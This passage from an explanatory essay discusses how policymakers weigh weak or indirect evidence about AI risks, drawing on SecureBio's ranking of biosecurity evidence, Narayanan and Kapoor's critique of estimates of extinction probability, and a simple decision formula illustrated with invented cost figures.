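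For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines recommend requiring a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect.) This stricter threshold fits catastrophic risks badly because, although it reduces false alarms, it makes real effects easier to miss. If the laboratory trial's 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds assumes the usual two-sided threshold, the stricter one would cut that chance to about 11%. The guidelines also tell researchers to report effect sizes and intervals, which matter more when missing a danger is the worse mistake. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

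Even a well-reported trial may not measure what a policymaker needs to know. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said people often fail to distinguish how well users perform with AI now from how well they would perform a few years after a model's release, once they had become better at using it. Estimating that later performance always involves a transfer of evidence.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ranks four kinds of evidence on AI and biological risk by strength. Theoretical arguments, including comparisons with AI's usefulness in other fields, are the weakest. Computer-based tests of a model's abilities are stronger, followed by trials with people in real laboratories and then actual incidents. A good trial costs millions of dollars, while researchers can develop a computer-based test for tens or hundreds of thousands and run it cheaply on each new model.

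SecureBio proposes using the cheap tests to keep the results of the expensive trials up to date. Researchers would identify where an AI model failed to help participants in a trial and build a test for that failure. If a later model passes the test, they have reason to think the trial understates the later model's effect. RAND's retest of its cyber challenges worked in a similar way. Researchers would need further trials to check the link between the test and the trial results, because a model that passes a test might still be hard for a novice to use.

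The ranking has exceptions. A good computer test of a new model may be more informative about that model than a trial of an old one. Theory supported by experiments in another domain can also be stronger evidence than SecureBio's lowest rank suggests, as the research on automation bias was.

### Acting early or waiting for direct evidence

SecureBio argues that critics who demand better evidence rarely consider the risk of waiting for it. Only an attack or a near miss would provide conclusive evidence about AI-enabled bioterrorism, and even then investigators might struggle to show that AI had made the difference. Wrongly declaring a model safe would do far more harm than wrongly declaring it dangerous, so SecureBio thinks governments must accept more uncertainty when assessing this risk than they do when approving drugs.

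In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who also studied that year's election deepfakes, argue against three ways of estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Past frequencies don't help because there is no suitable reference class. There is also no theory for calculating the chance, as there is for an asteroid's path. The third way is personal judgement, but nobody can check forecasters' skill on events so rare. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people on the basis of such estimates, since citizens who disagree have no way to assess the estimates.

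One reply is that a government can't avoid judging the risk. If it does nothing, it is acting as though the danger were small or the remedy costly, and that judgement also needs support. Guyatt and colleagues similarly hold that even very weak indirect evidence is better than none. But they also warn that early in the covid-19 pandemic, indirect evidence produced misguided enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine as a treatment. Acting on weak evidence can itself do harm and draw attention away from better options.

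Narayanan and Kapoor could also answer that declining to use a number doesn't mean ignoring the danger. They favour policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk is large or small. Their argument also doesn't rule out all indirect evidence. It is strongest for extinction, which has no precedent, and weaker for a harm with parts that researchers can test, such as a chatbot's replies to someone in crisis.

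### How stakes and reversibility change the answer

Suppose a trial will settle in a year whether a borrowed finding holds, and a government must decide whether to act in the meantime. Acting would prevent the harm for that year if the finding holds. It would also cost something either way, and if the finding turns out to be wrong there may be lasting costs, such as a rule that legislators find hard to repeal. Acting now is better on average if

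p × L > C + (1 − p) × K

where p is the probability that the finding holds, L the loss prevented, C the cost of acting for the year and K the lasting cost of having acted wrongly. The figures in the table are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Situation | L | C | K | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate harm, rule that expires | 20 | 2 | 0 | 10% |
| Moderate harm, rule that is hard to repeal | 20 | 2 | 30 | 64% |
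| Severe harm, rule that is hard to repeal | 1,000 | 2 | 30 | 3% |

An analyst who can say only that p is between 15% and 50% still has a clear answer in all three situations: act in the first, wait in the second and act in the third. A better estimate would not change these decisions. If the threshold were 30%, a better estimate could change the decision, and the government would have good reason to pay for direct evidence quickly.

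The calculation also supports making rules easy to undo. Making the rule in the second row expire after a year lowers the threshold from 64% to 10%. JCOTS's proposal to review a chatbot law after a year would also help, but only if legislators are willing to change the law afterwards.

The same formula becomes hard to trust when the stakes are extreme. If the possible loss is a trillion dollars, the threshold in the third row falls to about 0.003%, and almost any alarming analogy would seem to justify action. No borrowed estimate can distinguish a probability of 0.003% from one a hundred times smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most convincing here, because the decision would depend almost entirely on a number that nobody can check. Yet waiting could also do the most harm when the possible loss is large and uncertain. A government can depend less on the number by starting with measures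 that are cheap, reversible or useful against other dangers too. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, also guards against people who would misuse biology without AI.
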